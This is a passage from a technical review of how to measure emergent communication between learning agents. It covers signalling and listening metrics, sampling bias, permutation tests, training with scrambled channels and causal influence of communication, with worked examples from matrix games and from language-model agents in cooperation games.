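An agent that always sends A has the lowest possible message entropy, and one that sends uniformly random symbols has the highest, but neither conveys any information. Some papers still report message entropy and take a low value as a sign that the speaker uses its symbols consistently.

Mutual information depends on both the overall entropy of the messages and their entropy within each situation, so neither entropy alone is enough to determine it. Lowe and colleagues conclude that entropy measures neither signalling nor listening, and recommend using it only to diagnose how a policy behaves.

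Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, had pairs of agents running on the same language model each send the other ten numbers before choosing whether to cooperate in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent's instructions gave it a cooperative or a selfish personality. The agents had not trained together, so their numbers are not an emergent code in the strict sense, but the same statistics apply.

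The researchers scaled entropy so that 1 means equal use of every number that occurred. When they told GPT-4o agents to send messages made of ordinary decimal numbers, the messages' entropy in single-round games was between 0.39 and 0.50, compared with 0.98 for numbers from a random generator. Much of the regularity came from the payoffs. In a game where mutual cooperation paid 5, for example, 5 made up 65% of everything the agents sent.

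But regular messages did not always help predict what their sender would do. In Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is rewarded only if both players do it, the most common exchange was a row of 4s from the cooperative agent and a row of 3s from the selfish one, which occurred in 18 of 50 runs. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of those runs and defected in the other nine.

### Instantaneous coordination

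Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula as SC, but with the other agent's next action in place of the speaker's own. It can be high when the other agent ignored the message and low when the agent responded to it, so a high value is not reliable evidence of a response, even though the message arrives before the action.

#### A listener that IC misses

Lowe and colleagues describe a speaker that always truthfully announces its next action to a listener that always makes the best reply. Both agents can see the payoffs, which are drawn at random for each game. With two actions, left and right, the listener faces four equally common kinds of payoff table.

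| Kind of payoff table | Reply to "left" | Reply to "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Left is always better | Left | Left |
| Right is always better | Right | Right |
| Matching is better | Left | Right |
| Not matching is better | Right | Left |

The listener takes every announcement into account, and in half of the games its action depends on the announcement. But over the whole log, the actions left and right follow each announcement equally often, so IC is zero. If the announcements "left" and "right" are equally common, every cell of the count table is ¼.

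Calculating the mutual information within each kind of table instead gives 0 for the first two and ln 2 for the others, or 0.35 nats on average. This correction is easy when there are four known situations. It is much harder when payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, because no situation occurs twice and the log contains only one reply in each. Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC) partly to overcome this failure. CIC changes the message while holding the situation fixed.

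Jaques and colleagues found a similar problem in two games where five agents gather apples. Even agents trained with an influence reward did not show high IC across all time steps. IC was high only on steps where a speaker's influence was at least average, and influence exceeded its average on fewer than 10% of steps. The researchers concluded that listeners respond selectively, when a message is useful to them. That is plausible, and it means that IC computed over a whole log can be very low even when listeners do respond to some messages. However, finding the influential steps requires access to the listener's policy, so this version of IC cannot be computed from logs alone.

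#### A high IC without any listening

Now suppose both agents can see the same fair coin. The speaker sends A for heads and B for tails. The listener goes left on heads and right on tails, and never reads the message. The log then contains only two combinations, A with left and B with right, each in half of the games:

IC = 2 × 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.25) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

This is the highest possible value for two actions, yet replacing every message with noise would not change any action. The coin determines both the message and the action, which makes it a common cause.

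In their summary of measures, Lowe and colleagues rate IC as sufficient but not necessary for positive listening. The random-payoff example supports their view that IC is not necessary, but the coin example contradicts their claim that it is sufficient. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they warn that listening is hard to detect by observing agents without intervening. IC would be sufficient if only the message could connect the speaker's situation to the listener's action. A referential game comes close to this because only the speaker knows the target and the experimenter shuffles the candidates.

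Situated environments rarely meet that condition. Two agents whose fields of view overlap may both react to the same apple. Both may clean a river early in every episode and gather apples later, so that one agent's messages correlate with the other's actions because both change with the time step. Or the speaker may report what the listener is already doing. If the speaker reports "she is walking north" and the listener keeps walking north, the message will match the action.

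Analysing heads and tails separately controls for the common cause, but it can't show whether the listener uses the message. Within the heads games, the message is always A and the action is always left, so the mutual information is zero, and the same holds for tails. This correctly removes the false evidence that the first listener uses the message. However, a second listener that ignores the coin and follows the message, going left on A and right on B, would produce exactly the same log and also get zero. No statistic computed from these logs can distinguish the two listeners, however many games we record. An experimenter would have to send A on tails and see which way the listener goes.

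### Classifiers that predict actions

Researchers can relate messages to actions more flexibly by training a separate classifier network to predict an action from a message, then testing it on unseen games. If the action is the speaker's own, good predictions indicate signalling, as SC does. If the action is the other agent's, good predictions have the same weakness as IC, because the classifier can exploit a common cause of the message and the action just as well as a real response to the message.

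The main advantage is that a classifier can take other inputs too. Comparing its performance with and without the message shows what the message adds to everything else the listener has. In terms of information, the quantity of interest is:

I(A; M | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, M)

Here A is the speaker's action, M its message, and O whatever the listener can observe for itself. If the speaker announces a turn that anyone could predict from the coin, SC is 0.69 nats, but this quantity is zero.

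The classifiers from the previous section, which predicted an opponent's action about as well without its message as with it, were of this kind. Lowe and colleagues got the same result when they gave the classifiers the agent's raw inputs and when they used a linear rule to predict the opponent's action from the last internal layer of the agent's policy network.

Accuracy can miss small amounts of information in a message. Suppose an opponent goes left 90% of the time overall, but 95% of the time after one message and 85% after another, and the two messages are equally common. The best guess is "left" after either message, so the classifier is right 90% of the time with or without the message. But the message carries about 0.014 nats of information about the action. Researchers can detect such differences by comparing the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the correct action with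 and without the message, using the same log-likelihood as in a referential game.

A classifier may also fail to learn a complicated code, particularly from few examples. A gain on unseen games that exceeds chance variation is therefore better evidence than the absence of a gain.

### Small samples inflate mutual information

SC and IC can also be too high for a purely statistical reason. Mutual information cannot be negative, so when its true value is zero, chance can only push the estimate up.

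As an extreme example, suppose an agent picks one of two messages and one of two actions by separate fair coin flips, and we record only two games. With probability ¼, both the message and the action differ between the games. Each message then appears to predict its action perfectly, and the estimated mutual information is ln 2 nats. Otherwise the estimate is 0. The average estimate is therefore about 0.17 nats, even though the true mutual information is 0.

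With more games, the error shrinks in a predictable way. If messages and actions are unrelated, the average estimate from N independent games is approximately:

(M − 1)(A − 1) / 2N

The numerator is the number of cells in the table of messages and actions that can vary freely once the totals are fixed. With more of these cells, an apparent pattern is more likely to arise by chance.

Lowe and colleagues measured the speaker consistency (SC) of randomly chosen messages as a baseline, using 1,000 test games for each of ten training runs. The true SC of random messages is zero, so the measured values show the estimate's bias.

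| Actions | Messages | Predicted bias | SC of random messages | SC of trained agents' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.0015 | 0.001 | 0.187 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0075 | 0.008 | 0.476 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.0315 | 0.016 | 0.541 |

The approximation fits the two smaller games well but is about twice the measured value for the largest. A likely reason is that the agents rarely used some of their eight actions, since an action that never occurs adds no counts to the table. The formula would give the measured value for between four and five actions.

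Entropy estimated from the same number of games is instead too low, by about (M − 1) / 2N. Ten equally common symbols have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Lowe and colleagues measured 2.298 for random messages, a shortfall that matches this formula.

The bias is far too small to explain the SC of the trained agents, but it matters for weak results. In the previous section, agents that played fixed payoff tables with eight actions had an SC of about 0.015 nats. Random messages with the same alphabet have an SC at least as high here, so that figure is not evidence of signalling.

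This bias becomes serious with smaller logs or larger alphabets. With 100 games instead of 1,000, the predicted bias in the largest game would be 0.315 nats, more than the SC of the trained agents in the smallest game. If agents send strings of three symbols from an alphabet of ten, there are 1,000 possible messages, and most of those in a short log may occur only once. A message that occurs once predicts its action perfectly in the log, so the estimate approaches the full entropy of the actions even if the agent is babbling.

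Reporting the highest of several estimates can add to the bias. Jaques and colleagues calculated IC for every pair of agents and reported the highest value. Five agents form 20 speaker-listener pairs, and the largest of 20 noisy estimates will usually be well above their average.

### Permutation tests

Researchers can measure the bias in their own data with a permutation test instead of relying on an approximate formula. The test shuffles which message goes with which action. This removes any real connection between them but leaves the number of games and the frequency of every message and action unchanged. Researchers recalculate the mutual information after each of several hundred shuffles. If the original value exceeds almost all of the shuffled ones, sampling error is unlikely to explain it. The comparison remains valid because the bias affects the original and shuffled values alike.

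Buscemi and colleagues used this test to check whether their language models responded to the numbers they received. They reduced each message to its most frequent number, kept the five most common of these as separate categories and grouped the rest as "other". Then they estimated the mutual information between this category and the receiver's choice to cooperate or defect, and compared it with estimates from 300 shuffles. They ran a separate test for each combination of language model, game, pair of personalities and number format, except where the agents always made the same choice or there were too few data.

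The table gives the share of combinations with a significant result at the 5% level.

| Source of the numbers | Single-round games | Ten-round games |
|---|---|---|
| Agents told to send a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Agents told to output random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Random generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Chance alone would produce about three significant results in each cell. The generator's counts stay at or below that, while the agents' counts are clearly above it, even when nobody told the agents to communicate.

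The researchers noticed that the comparison might be unfair because random numbers seldom repeat. Nearly all the generator's messages would fall into the "other" category, leaving little for the test to detect. They repeated the single-round analysis after sorting messages into four equal groups by average value. The contrast remained, with 28 of 117 results significant for the agents' numbers and 3 of 53 for the generator's.

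These results make sampling error a poor explanation. But a permutation test cannot rule out a common cause, because shuffling breaks every connection between messages and actions, whatever produced it. Buscemi and colleagues argue that single-round games exclude one because the agents have no shared history and their personalities are fixed, so the received message should be the only thing that varies from the receiver's point of view.

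That argument leaves out the receiver's own message, which also varies and which the receiver sees before it acts. The second agent writes its numbers after reading the first agent's and sometimes builds on them. In one run, the first agent sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence and the second continued it. If the first agent's action followed from its own numbers, that action would also correlate with the second agent's reply, even if the first agent ignored the reply.

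A larger doubt is that each test pools the choices of both agents, and in mixed pairs one agent is cooperative and the other selfish. In the most common exchange between such GPT-4o agents in Snowdrift, a game about who clears a blocked road, the cooperative agent sent a row of 3s and then cooperated, while the selfish agent sent a row of 5s and then defected. In the pooled log of these exchanges, agents that receive 5s always cooperate and agents that receive 3s always defect. Two agents that acted only on their assigned personalities would produce the same pattern without reading any messages.

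Shuffling messages only among agents with the same role would prevent this, but the published procedure does not include this restriction. For each source of numbers, up to 32 combinations are mixed pairs, enough to cover all 21 or 23 significant results in the single-round games, although the reported counts do not show which pairs produced them. The random generator does not help settle the matter because it gives both agents the same kind of numbers, so personality could not link messages to actions in that condition.

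## Training agents with a broken channel

A log of finished games can show that messages match actions, but not whether the messages had any effect. Researchers can partly answer this by breaking the channel before training starts, so that no message ever reaches another agent. Any signalling that still appears must then have a cause other than the messages' influence on other agents.

Lowe and colleagues ran this experiment in 2019. They traced the signalling that remained to the way they had built the agents' networks.

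### Matrix communication games

The agents played matrix communication games, which are payoff tables with a message channel added. Suppose the computer draws this table for one round, with agent 1's payoff listed first:

| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes left** | 2.1, 0.4 | −0.8, −1.3 |
| **Agent 1 goes right** | 0.5, −0.6 | −2.2, 1.9 |

Both agents see the whole table. A coin toss picks agent 2 to speak first, and it sends the symbol C. Agent 1 sees the C and replies with A. Both agents then act at the same time, each knowing both symbols but not the other's choice. Both go left, so agent 1 earns 2.1 and agent 2 earns 0.4. The computer draws a new table for the next round, and neither agent remembers the old one.

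Each payoff comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1.7 and 1.7. The game is "general-sum" because the two agents have different payoffs, and their interests overlap in some rounds and clash in others. Lowe and colleagues used tables with 2, 4 and 8 actions per agent, and gave the agents 4, 6 and 10 symbols respectively. There were always more symbols than actions, so an agent could have a separate symbol for every action.

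Each agent was a small neural network. The payoffs and symbols passed through two hidden layers, which turned them into a list of numbers. Three output layers then read the same list. One gave the action probabilities, one gave the message probabilities, and one estimated the reward the agent would earn. The agents learned by REINFORCE, with this loss for actions:

−ln π(a | o) × (r − V(o))

Here π(a | o) is the probability the agent gave to the action it took, r is the reward it earned, and V(o) is the reward it expected. An action therefore becomes more likely only if it earned more than expected. The researchers used the same formula to train the messages, but with a weight of 0.1, and gave the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01. They trained the agents for 250,000 episodes and repeated each condition with ten random seeds.

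### Fixed and changing payoffs

When Lowe and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed throughout training, the agents' speaker consistency (SC) stayed close to zero, averaging 0.000 nats in random payoff tables with two actions and 0.001 in those with four. In most games, each agent settled on a single action. Agents kept changing their actions in games of pure conflict such as Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Even so, SC in Matching Pennies was only 0.011.

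These results are weak evidence about whether the agents could have learned to signal. An agent that always takes the same action has an SC of zero whatever it sends, and if the payoff table never changes, it has nothing new to report. In Matching Pennies the actions did vary, but a player loses if its opponent can predict its action, so it has no reason to reveal that action in a message.

With new payoffs every round, SC rose to between about 0.2 and 0.5 nats, depending on the size of the payoff table. Context independence was 0.408 with two actions, 0.369 with four and 0.182 with eight, about three to nine times as high as for random messages. The messages also had lower entropy than random ones. Plots of one pair's policies showed that one agent clearly signalled its next action.

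Communication also seemed plausible because agents can't rely on habit when payoffs change. A researcher who stopped here would probably have reported that communication had emerged.

### Breaking the channel

Lowe and colleagues then compared the default agents with agents trained under three other conditions.

- **Scrambled messages.** The computer replaced every symbol with a random one before either agent saw it.
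- **Separate networks.** Messages came from a network that shared no parameters with the action network.
- **Untrained messages.** The researchers set the weight on the message loss to zero, so reward never shaped the message layer.

The table shows the SC and the average reward in each condition.

| Condition | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions | Reward, 2 actions | Reward, 4 actions | Reward, 8 actions |
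|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.12 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| Untrained messages | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 1.07 |

The default SC values differ slightly from those in the previous section because they come from the last 10,000 games of training instead of separate test games.

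Scrambling rules out two ways messages could come to match actions. The more obvious one is that the listener responds, both agents benefit, and reward strengthens the code. The other involves only the speaker, which normally sees its own symbol before it acts. It could pick a symbol at random and follow it, which would produce a high SC even though the agent had no plan to announce. In this condition, the computer hid the original symbol from both agents, so neither could act on it.

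Agents trained with a broken channel still had an SC of 0.198 in the smallest game, almost the same as with a working channel. Agents trained on task reward alone can therefore end up signalling even when nobody can respond, a possibility that the argument from incentives left open.

The experiment shows less clearly whether a working channel increases SC, because results varied a lot between runs. In the four-action game, the reported error implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 nats between default runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 0.2 nats between the default and scrambled conditions. But the main conclusion does not depend on that comparison, because the scrambled agents' SC is far above zero.

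The result also changes what counts as a high SC. To support a claim of communication, an agent's SC should be compared with the SC of the same kind of agent when its messages don't reach the other agent. In the two-action game, these values were 0.202 and 0.198, a difference of just 0.004. Comparing 0.202 with the near-zero SC of randomly generated messages, or running a permutation test, would show only that the messages and actions are related.

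Scrambling is also a fairer way to compare rewards than removing the channel, because it controls for the extra capacity that Lazaridou and Baroni warn might help agents learn. Agents trained with scrambled messages have the same inputs, outputs and number of parameters as the default agents, and lose only the content of the messages. They have to learn to ignore some noise, which could make their task slightly harder, but the default agents still did not earn measurably higher rewards.

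### How an untrained layer comes to signal

SC remained high in the condition with untrained messages, even though the message layer learned nothing from the reward. The entropy bonus cannot explain this, since it pushes messages towards randomness. The information must therefore come from the hidden layers, which the message layer shares with the action layer.

An output layer scores each option by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden layer. With two actions, this draws a flat boundary through the space of hidden numbers, with left chosen on one side and right on the other. To choose well, the network has to arrange the hidden numbers so that most games in which it should go left fall on one side of the boundary. Training therefore sorts the games by intended action before they reach any output layer.

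The message layer divides the same space with its own boundaries, and even randomly placed boundaries will usually separate the two groups of games to some extent.

A small example shows how much information can arise this way. Suppose the last hidden layer has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. h₁ is 3 if the agent is about to go left and −3 if it is about to go right, while h₂ is 1 or −1 at random. An untrained message layer with the arbitrary weights 0.5 and 0.8 computes s = 0.5h₁ + 0.8h₂. It then sends A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) and B otherwise.

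| Intended action | h₁ | h₂ | Total s | Probability of sending A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| Left | 3 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Right | −3 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| Right | −3 | −1 | −2.3 | 0.09 |

On average, the agent sends A 79% of the time before going left and 21% of the time before going right. If it goes each way equally often, its SC is about 0.18 nats, although nobody chose the weights to convey anything. A weight of −0.5 on h₁ would give the same SC with the symbols swapped. The messages would be uninformative only if that weight were close to zero.

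Suppose that further training makes the agent more decisive and moves h₁ to 6 and −6. The agent then sends A before going left 94% of the time, and SC rises to about 0.46 nats, even though the message layer has not changed. Somebody who plotted SC during training would see it rise and might reasonably conclude that the agent was learning a language.

An agent sends its message before it has seen the full exchange, but its input includes the payoffs from the beginning. If the symbols have little effect on what it does, its hidden layers will sort the games in nearly the same way when it sends the message as when it acts.

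Lowe and colleagues checked this explanation by examining the hidden layers. They recorded the last hidden layer for 100 random two-action games and plotted the results in three dimensions using principal component analysis, which compresses many numbers into a few while keeping as much of their variation as possible. The games separated by the agent's action in the shared network but not in a separate message network. This is what the explanation predicts, though the plots are only a visual check on a small sample.

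The results for separate networks are stronger evidence. SC fell by 86% with two actions, 76% with four and 96% with eight, while rewards hardly changed, so the agents were still choosing their actions about as well as before. The researchers' conclusion that SC "completely disappears" when the networks are separate is a little too strong, because the remaining 0.124 nats in the four-action game is about eleven standard errors above zero.

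This remainder may come from a small amount of real communication, since the agents with separate networks had a working channel. It could also arise because both the message and the action depend on the payoffs. Even if a message network responded to the payoffs arbitrarily, its messages would probably correlate slightly with the action. Training agents with separate networks and scrambled messages would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the four conditions combines the two changes.

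The separate message networks also show that the pressure to signal was weak. Reward trained them throughout and their messages reached the other agent, so they could have learned to make clear announcements if doing so had increased reward. The argument from incentives therefore seems roughly right about what reward does in these games. It fails because reward for good actions also shapes the messages when actions and messages come from the same hidden layers.

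### Why the listeners ignored informative messages

However the messages came to match actions, they contained information about what the speaker would do next. It may seem strange that the listeners did not learn to use it.

In the example round, agent 2 does best by matching agent 1, so it would benefit from knowing that agent 1 will go left. But agent 2 can see that left gives agent 1 a higher payoff whatever agent 2 does (2.1 instead of 0.5, or −0.8 instead of −2.2). If agent 1 always sent A before going left, the message would only confirm what agent 2 could already work out.

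The same reasoning applies to accidental signals in general. When the channel is scrambled, the speaker's message and action both depend on the payoffs and the replacement symbols, all of which the listener also sees. Given these, the network draws the message and the action independently, so I(A; M | O), in the notation of the previous section, is zero even though SC is not. A listener that knew the speaker's policy could not predict the action any better by reading the original message.

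A real listener does not know the speaker's policy perfectly, so it might still use the message as a summary of a complicated table. But the classifiers described earlier predicted a default agent's action about as well without its message as with it, so the message's information was available to the listener but redundant.

Better messages might not have helped much either. In a two-action table, an agent's best reply follows one of four equally common patterns: always play left, always play right, match the partner, or do the opposite. The two agents' patterns can therefore combine in 16 equally likely ways.

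| Number of action pairs that are best replies to each other | Combinations out of 16 | Possible use of a message |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | Confirms an outcome that the payoffs already identify |
| Two | 2 | Could settle which pair to choose |
| None | 2 | One agent wants to match and the other does not, so an honest announcement can hurt its sender |

Messages seem most useful in the two combinations with two stable outcomes, which include the choice between the opera and the fight. But both agents can see the whole payoff table, so they could solve even these without messages by following a shared rule, such as choosing the outcome with the larger total payoff. This calculation assumes that agents look for best replies, which trained networks do only roughly, but it still suggests that redrawing the payoffs created much less need for communication than it might appear.

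### Repeated games

Agents that meet repeatedly might have more reason to establish a code. Lowe and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each agent could see both agents' actions and messages from the previous five rounds. They also replaced REINFORCE with A2C, a related algorithm that here learned from the rewards of several successive rounds, and made the agents value future rewards, discounted by 10% per round.

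| Condition | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.169 | 0.130 | 0.269 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.195 | 0.127 | 0.208 |
| Separate networks | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.000 |

As before, scrambling made no clear difference, and separate networks removed almost all of the signalling, this time in the four-action game as well. In the two larger games, SC fell to about a quarter of its earlier value with four actions and about half with eight. The researchers changed the memory, the algorithm and the value of future reward together, so the results do not show which of these caused the drop.

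### How far the result generalizes

The experiment used very small games, single-symbol messages and one basic network design. Lowe and colleagues report similar behaviour whether the agents speak simultaneously or only one of them speaks. They conjecture that the same failure could occur whenever actions and messages share hidden layers, which is common in reinforcement learning, but they expect it to be at most an occasional problem. Their main purpose was to show that researchers need to understand what their measures detect.

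The explanation for the signalling should carry over fairly well to larger systems, because it requires only shared hidden layers and simple output layers. The strength of the effect is harder to predict, because in a more complicated task the hidden layers may have to represent many things besides the next action, and an accidental message could reflect any of them. Repeating the four conditions with other kinds of networks would be the most direct test, but no such replication seems to have been published.

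The lack of listening probably depends more on the particular game. Both agents saw all the payoffs, so later researchers adapted the game to remove this redundancy. In *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* (2020), each agent receives a private number, 0 or 1, and must decide whether all the agents received the same one. The correct answer is yes half of the time, so agents that guess earn an average of 0.5 out of 1. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (2023) extends the game to any range of numbers and lets each agent broadcast one message before answering. An agent's own number does not help it answer, so a team that reliably beats chance must be communicating. Because these papers changed the game rather than repeating the experiment, their success does not contradict the original result.

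The agents' mixed interests may also have discouraged listening. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) found that agents rewarded for their joint success negotiated much better with a free message channel than with any other form of communication tested. But *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) varied the degree of conflict between a sender and a receiver, and found that standard learning algorithms could produce communication under partial competition, in proportion to how much the agents' interests allowed them to cooperate. The random payoff tables lie somewhere between full cooperation and full conflict, so conflict alone probably does not explain why the listeners paid so little attention.

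Random messages can also affect agents that have not trained with them. Buscemi and colleagues tested language models in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and pairs of cooperative agents running on Mistral Large cooperated at least 85% of the time in most conditions. When the researchers used random numbers as the messages, cooperation fell to 61% with decimal numbers and 57% with hexadecimal ones. The agents trained on scrambled messages had 250,000 episodes to learn that the symbols were noise, whereas the language models had no such training.

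## Changing the message and measuring the listener's response

Training with scrambled messages shows what agents do when nobody can respond to a message, but not how strongly an ordinary trained listener responds. A more direct way to measure this is to keep the situation fixed, change only the message, and see whether the listener's behaviour changes. Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure that does this, the causal influence of communication (CIC), and Jaques and colleagues developed a close variant at the same time.

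### How to calculate CIC

The basic version is called one-step CIC because it measures the effect of a single symbol on the listener's next action.

1. Generate a game and store what each agent observes.
2. Feed the listener's network its observation and one possible message, and read off the probability of each action.
3. Repeat this for every other possible message without changing the observation.
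4. Give each message a weight. In the published algorithm, this is the probability that the speaker would send that message in this game.
5. Calculate the mutual information between message and action from the weights and probabilities.
6. Do the same for many games and take the average.

If o is the listener's observation and p(m) is the weight on message m, the result for one game is:

CIC(o) = Σ p(m) D( π(· | o, m) ‖ π̄(· | o) ), where π̄(a | o) = Σ p(m) π(a | o, m)

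The average policy π̄ describes how the listener would behave if it didn't know which message it had received. CIC is the average divergence from that policy once the listener knows the message.

Suppose a listener goes left 90% of the time after message A and 60% after message B, and the messages have equal weights. On average it goes left 75% of the time. The divergence from this average is 0.072 nats after A and 0.054 nats after B. CIC is the mean of the two divergences, 0.063 nats, which is about 9% of the maximum of ln 2. Left is the more likely action after either message, so a researcher who looked only at the most likely action would miss the effect.

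The network outputs exact probabilities, so the result for a single game doesn't have the small-sample bias that inflates mutual information estimated from logs. The only randomness comes from the choice of games.

### What the experimenter must hold fixed

In the earlier example, both agents could see the coin and the message always matched it, so no one could tell from the logs whether the listener was following the coin or the message.

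To measure CIC, the experimenter creates the missing case by keeping the coin at heads and sending B, the symbol for tails. A listener that follows the coin still goes left, while one that follows the message goes right. If A and B are weighted equally, CIC is 0 for the first listener and 0.69 nats for the second. The coin cannot produce a false result here because it no longer determines the message.

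Changing the message reveals its effect only if everything else that affects the listener's action stays the same. Lowe and colleagues warn that researchers must condition on all these variables to avoid "back-door paths", routes that connect the message and the action through a shared cause. This is easy in their matrix games because each round is independent of earlier ones. The agents that Jaques and colleagues trained had a memory, so two agents that saw the same apple could act differently because of what happened ten steps earlier. The researchers therefore had to fix the memory's contents as well as the agent's current view.

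Even in the matrix games, the experimenter has to choose whether to hold the second speaker's reply fixed. This agent picks its symbol after hearing its partner's, and it sees both symbols before it acts. If the experimenter changes the partner's symbol and keeps the reply, CIC measures only the direct effect on the action. If the agent can choose a new reply, CIC also includes any effect that passes through the reply.

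Changing the message doesn't help much unless the experimenter also compares responses within each situation. For the truthful speaker and best-replying listener that instantaneous coordination (IC) misses, replacing the announcements at random but pooling the results over all payoff tables would still give an estimated effect of zero. Jaques and colleagues distinguish the general effect of an intervention from a counterfactual, which is what would have happened in one specific situation if only one thing had been different. CIC calculates the counterfactual effect in each situation before averaging, so opposite responses don't cancel out.

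### Choosing the weights

The case of the truthful speaker also shows a problem with the published formula. If both announcements have equal weights, CIC is ln 2 in the half of the games where the best reply depends on the announcement and 0 in the other half, so it averages about 0.35 nats.

But the published algorithm weights each message by the speaker's probability of sending it in that particular game. If the speaker always chooses the same action for a given payoff table and announces it truthfully, the message it sends has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 0, so the listener's response to the other message doesn't count. The average policy π̄ is then identical to the listener's policy after the real message, and CIC is zero in every game even though the listener acts on every announcement.

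The result also changes if the speaker becomes more reliable while the listener stays the same.

| Announcements that are truthful | CIC with the speaker's own weights |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 nats |
| 90% | 0.16 nats |
| 99% | 0.03 nats |
| 100% | 0 |

CIC is highest when the announcements are random and therefore useless. A researcher who plotted CIC during training could see it fall as the speaker settled on a clear code, and wrongly conclude that the listener had stopped responding to the announcements.

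Equal weights avoid this problem, but they also count the listener's reactions to messages it never receives. Suppose there are four symbols, but the speaker only ever sends A and B. The listener goes left after either of them, and would go right after C or D. With equal weights, CIC is 0.69 nats, even though the messages the listener receives never change its action. Neural networks can respond in arbitrary ways to inputs they rarely saw in training, so such reactions may be fairly common.

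Researchers can instead weight each symbol by how often the speaker uses it across all games. This leaves out unused symbols but still includes messages that the speaker would not send in the current game. Zhang and Emu's test does essentially this by giving the receiver a message produced for a different question. Researchers can also average the speaker's policy over everything the listener cannot see.

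The table compares these weights for two pairs of agents. In the first pair, only the speaker sees a coin, and the listener uses the message to bet correctly every time. The second pair is the truthful speaker and its listener, who both see the payoffs. Each speaker has two symbols and a deterministic policy.

| Weights on the messages | Hidden coin | Visible payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's policy in this exact game | 0 | 0 |
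| Speaker's policy, averaged over what the listener can't see | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| Speaker's overall use of each symbol | 0.69 nats | 0.35 nats |
| Equal weights | 0.69 nats | 0.35 nats |

With the published weights, even the pair that communicates perfectly about a hidden coin scores zero. Averaging over what the listener cannot see fixes this. The corrected score measures how much the listener uses information it did not already have. It is zero when the payoffs are visible, because a listener that knew the speaker's policy could work out the announcement for itself.

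What CIC measures therefore depends on the message distribution. If messages are weighted by the speaker's own probabilities, CIC measures how much the speaker's actual variation in a given situation changes the listener's behaviour. With equal weights, it measures the listener's capacity to be influenced, whether or not any speaker uses that capacity. Both are reasonable to measure, but researchers should state which one they mean.

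A CIC above zero is sufficient to show positive listening, as Lowe and colleagues say, as long as the experimenter has held everything else fixed. They also rate it as necessary, but it isn't when messages are weighted by the speaker's own probabilities of sending them. A listener can then score zero just because its speaker is predictable.

### Message Effect in a game about tools and fruit

*Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) uses equal weights. In its game, one agent sees two tools and the other sees a fruit. They take turns either picking a tool, which ends the game, or sending one of ten symbols and letting the other agent continue. Both earn a reward if the chosen tool is the better one for that fruit.

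Their measure, Message Effect, is the divergence between the listener's policy after the real message and its average policy after alternative messages:

ME = D( p(z | m) ‖ p̃(z) )

Here z is the listener's next choice together with its next message. It makes sense to include the message because the agent with the fruit usually leaves the choice to its partner. A question about the fruit might change that agent's answer without changing its decision to continue, which a measure based only on choices would miss. The agents always send their most probable symbol during testing, so a measure weighted by what they actually send in each situation would be zero.

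The table gives results for agents with memory, tested on familiar kinds of fruit. Bouchacourt and Baroni count communication as bilateral if each agent sends at least one message with an effect above 0.1.

| | No channel | With channel |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool chosen | 88.5% | 97.4% |
| Effect of the fruit agent on the tool agent | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| Effect of the tool agent on the fruit agent | 0.06 | 1.8 |
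| Games with bilateral communication | 3.8% | 78% |

The agents without a channel receive a fixed dummy message, which the researchers replaced in the same way. Their small but positive scores are a useful baseline, because these agents could not have learned what any symbol meant. Their average of 0.11 is above the 0.1 threshold, so the threshold is not very demanding in one direction, although few of these games passed it in both.

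The size of the larger values is harder to interpret. If the real message were always among ten equally weighted alternatives, the response to it would make up at least a tenth of the average policy, and the divergence could not exceed ln 10 (2.30 nats). An average of 3.0 suggests that the comparison often left out the real message. Bouchacourt and Baroni sampled ten alternatives instead of using each symbol once, and ten independent draws from ten symbols miss any particular one about 35% of the time. This doesn't undermine the contrast between agents with and without a channel, but the values are not amounts of information in the usual sense.

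A larger effect did not mean better performance either. Agents without a memory had larger effects, 5.0 and 3.9, yet they chose the better tool slightly less often than agents with one, in 96.9% of games. One likely reason is that an agent with a memory can also use earlier messages. Message Effect holds the memory fixed, so it measures only what the latest message adds.

### CIC in the matrix games

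Lowe and colleagues used CIC to test whether their agents responded to messages in games with new payoffs every round. They trained five pairs for each size of payoff table and calculated CIC over 1,000 test games.

| Actions | Symbols | Reported minimum | Average CIC | Average above the minimum | Games with CIC less than 2% above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
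| 4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

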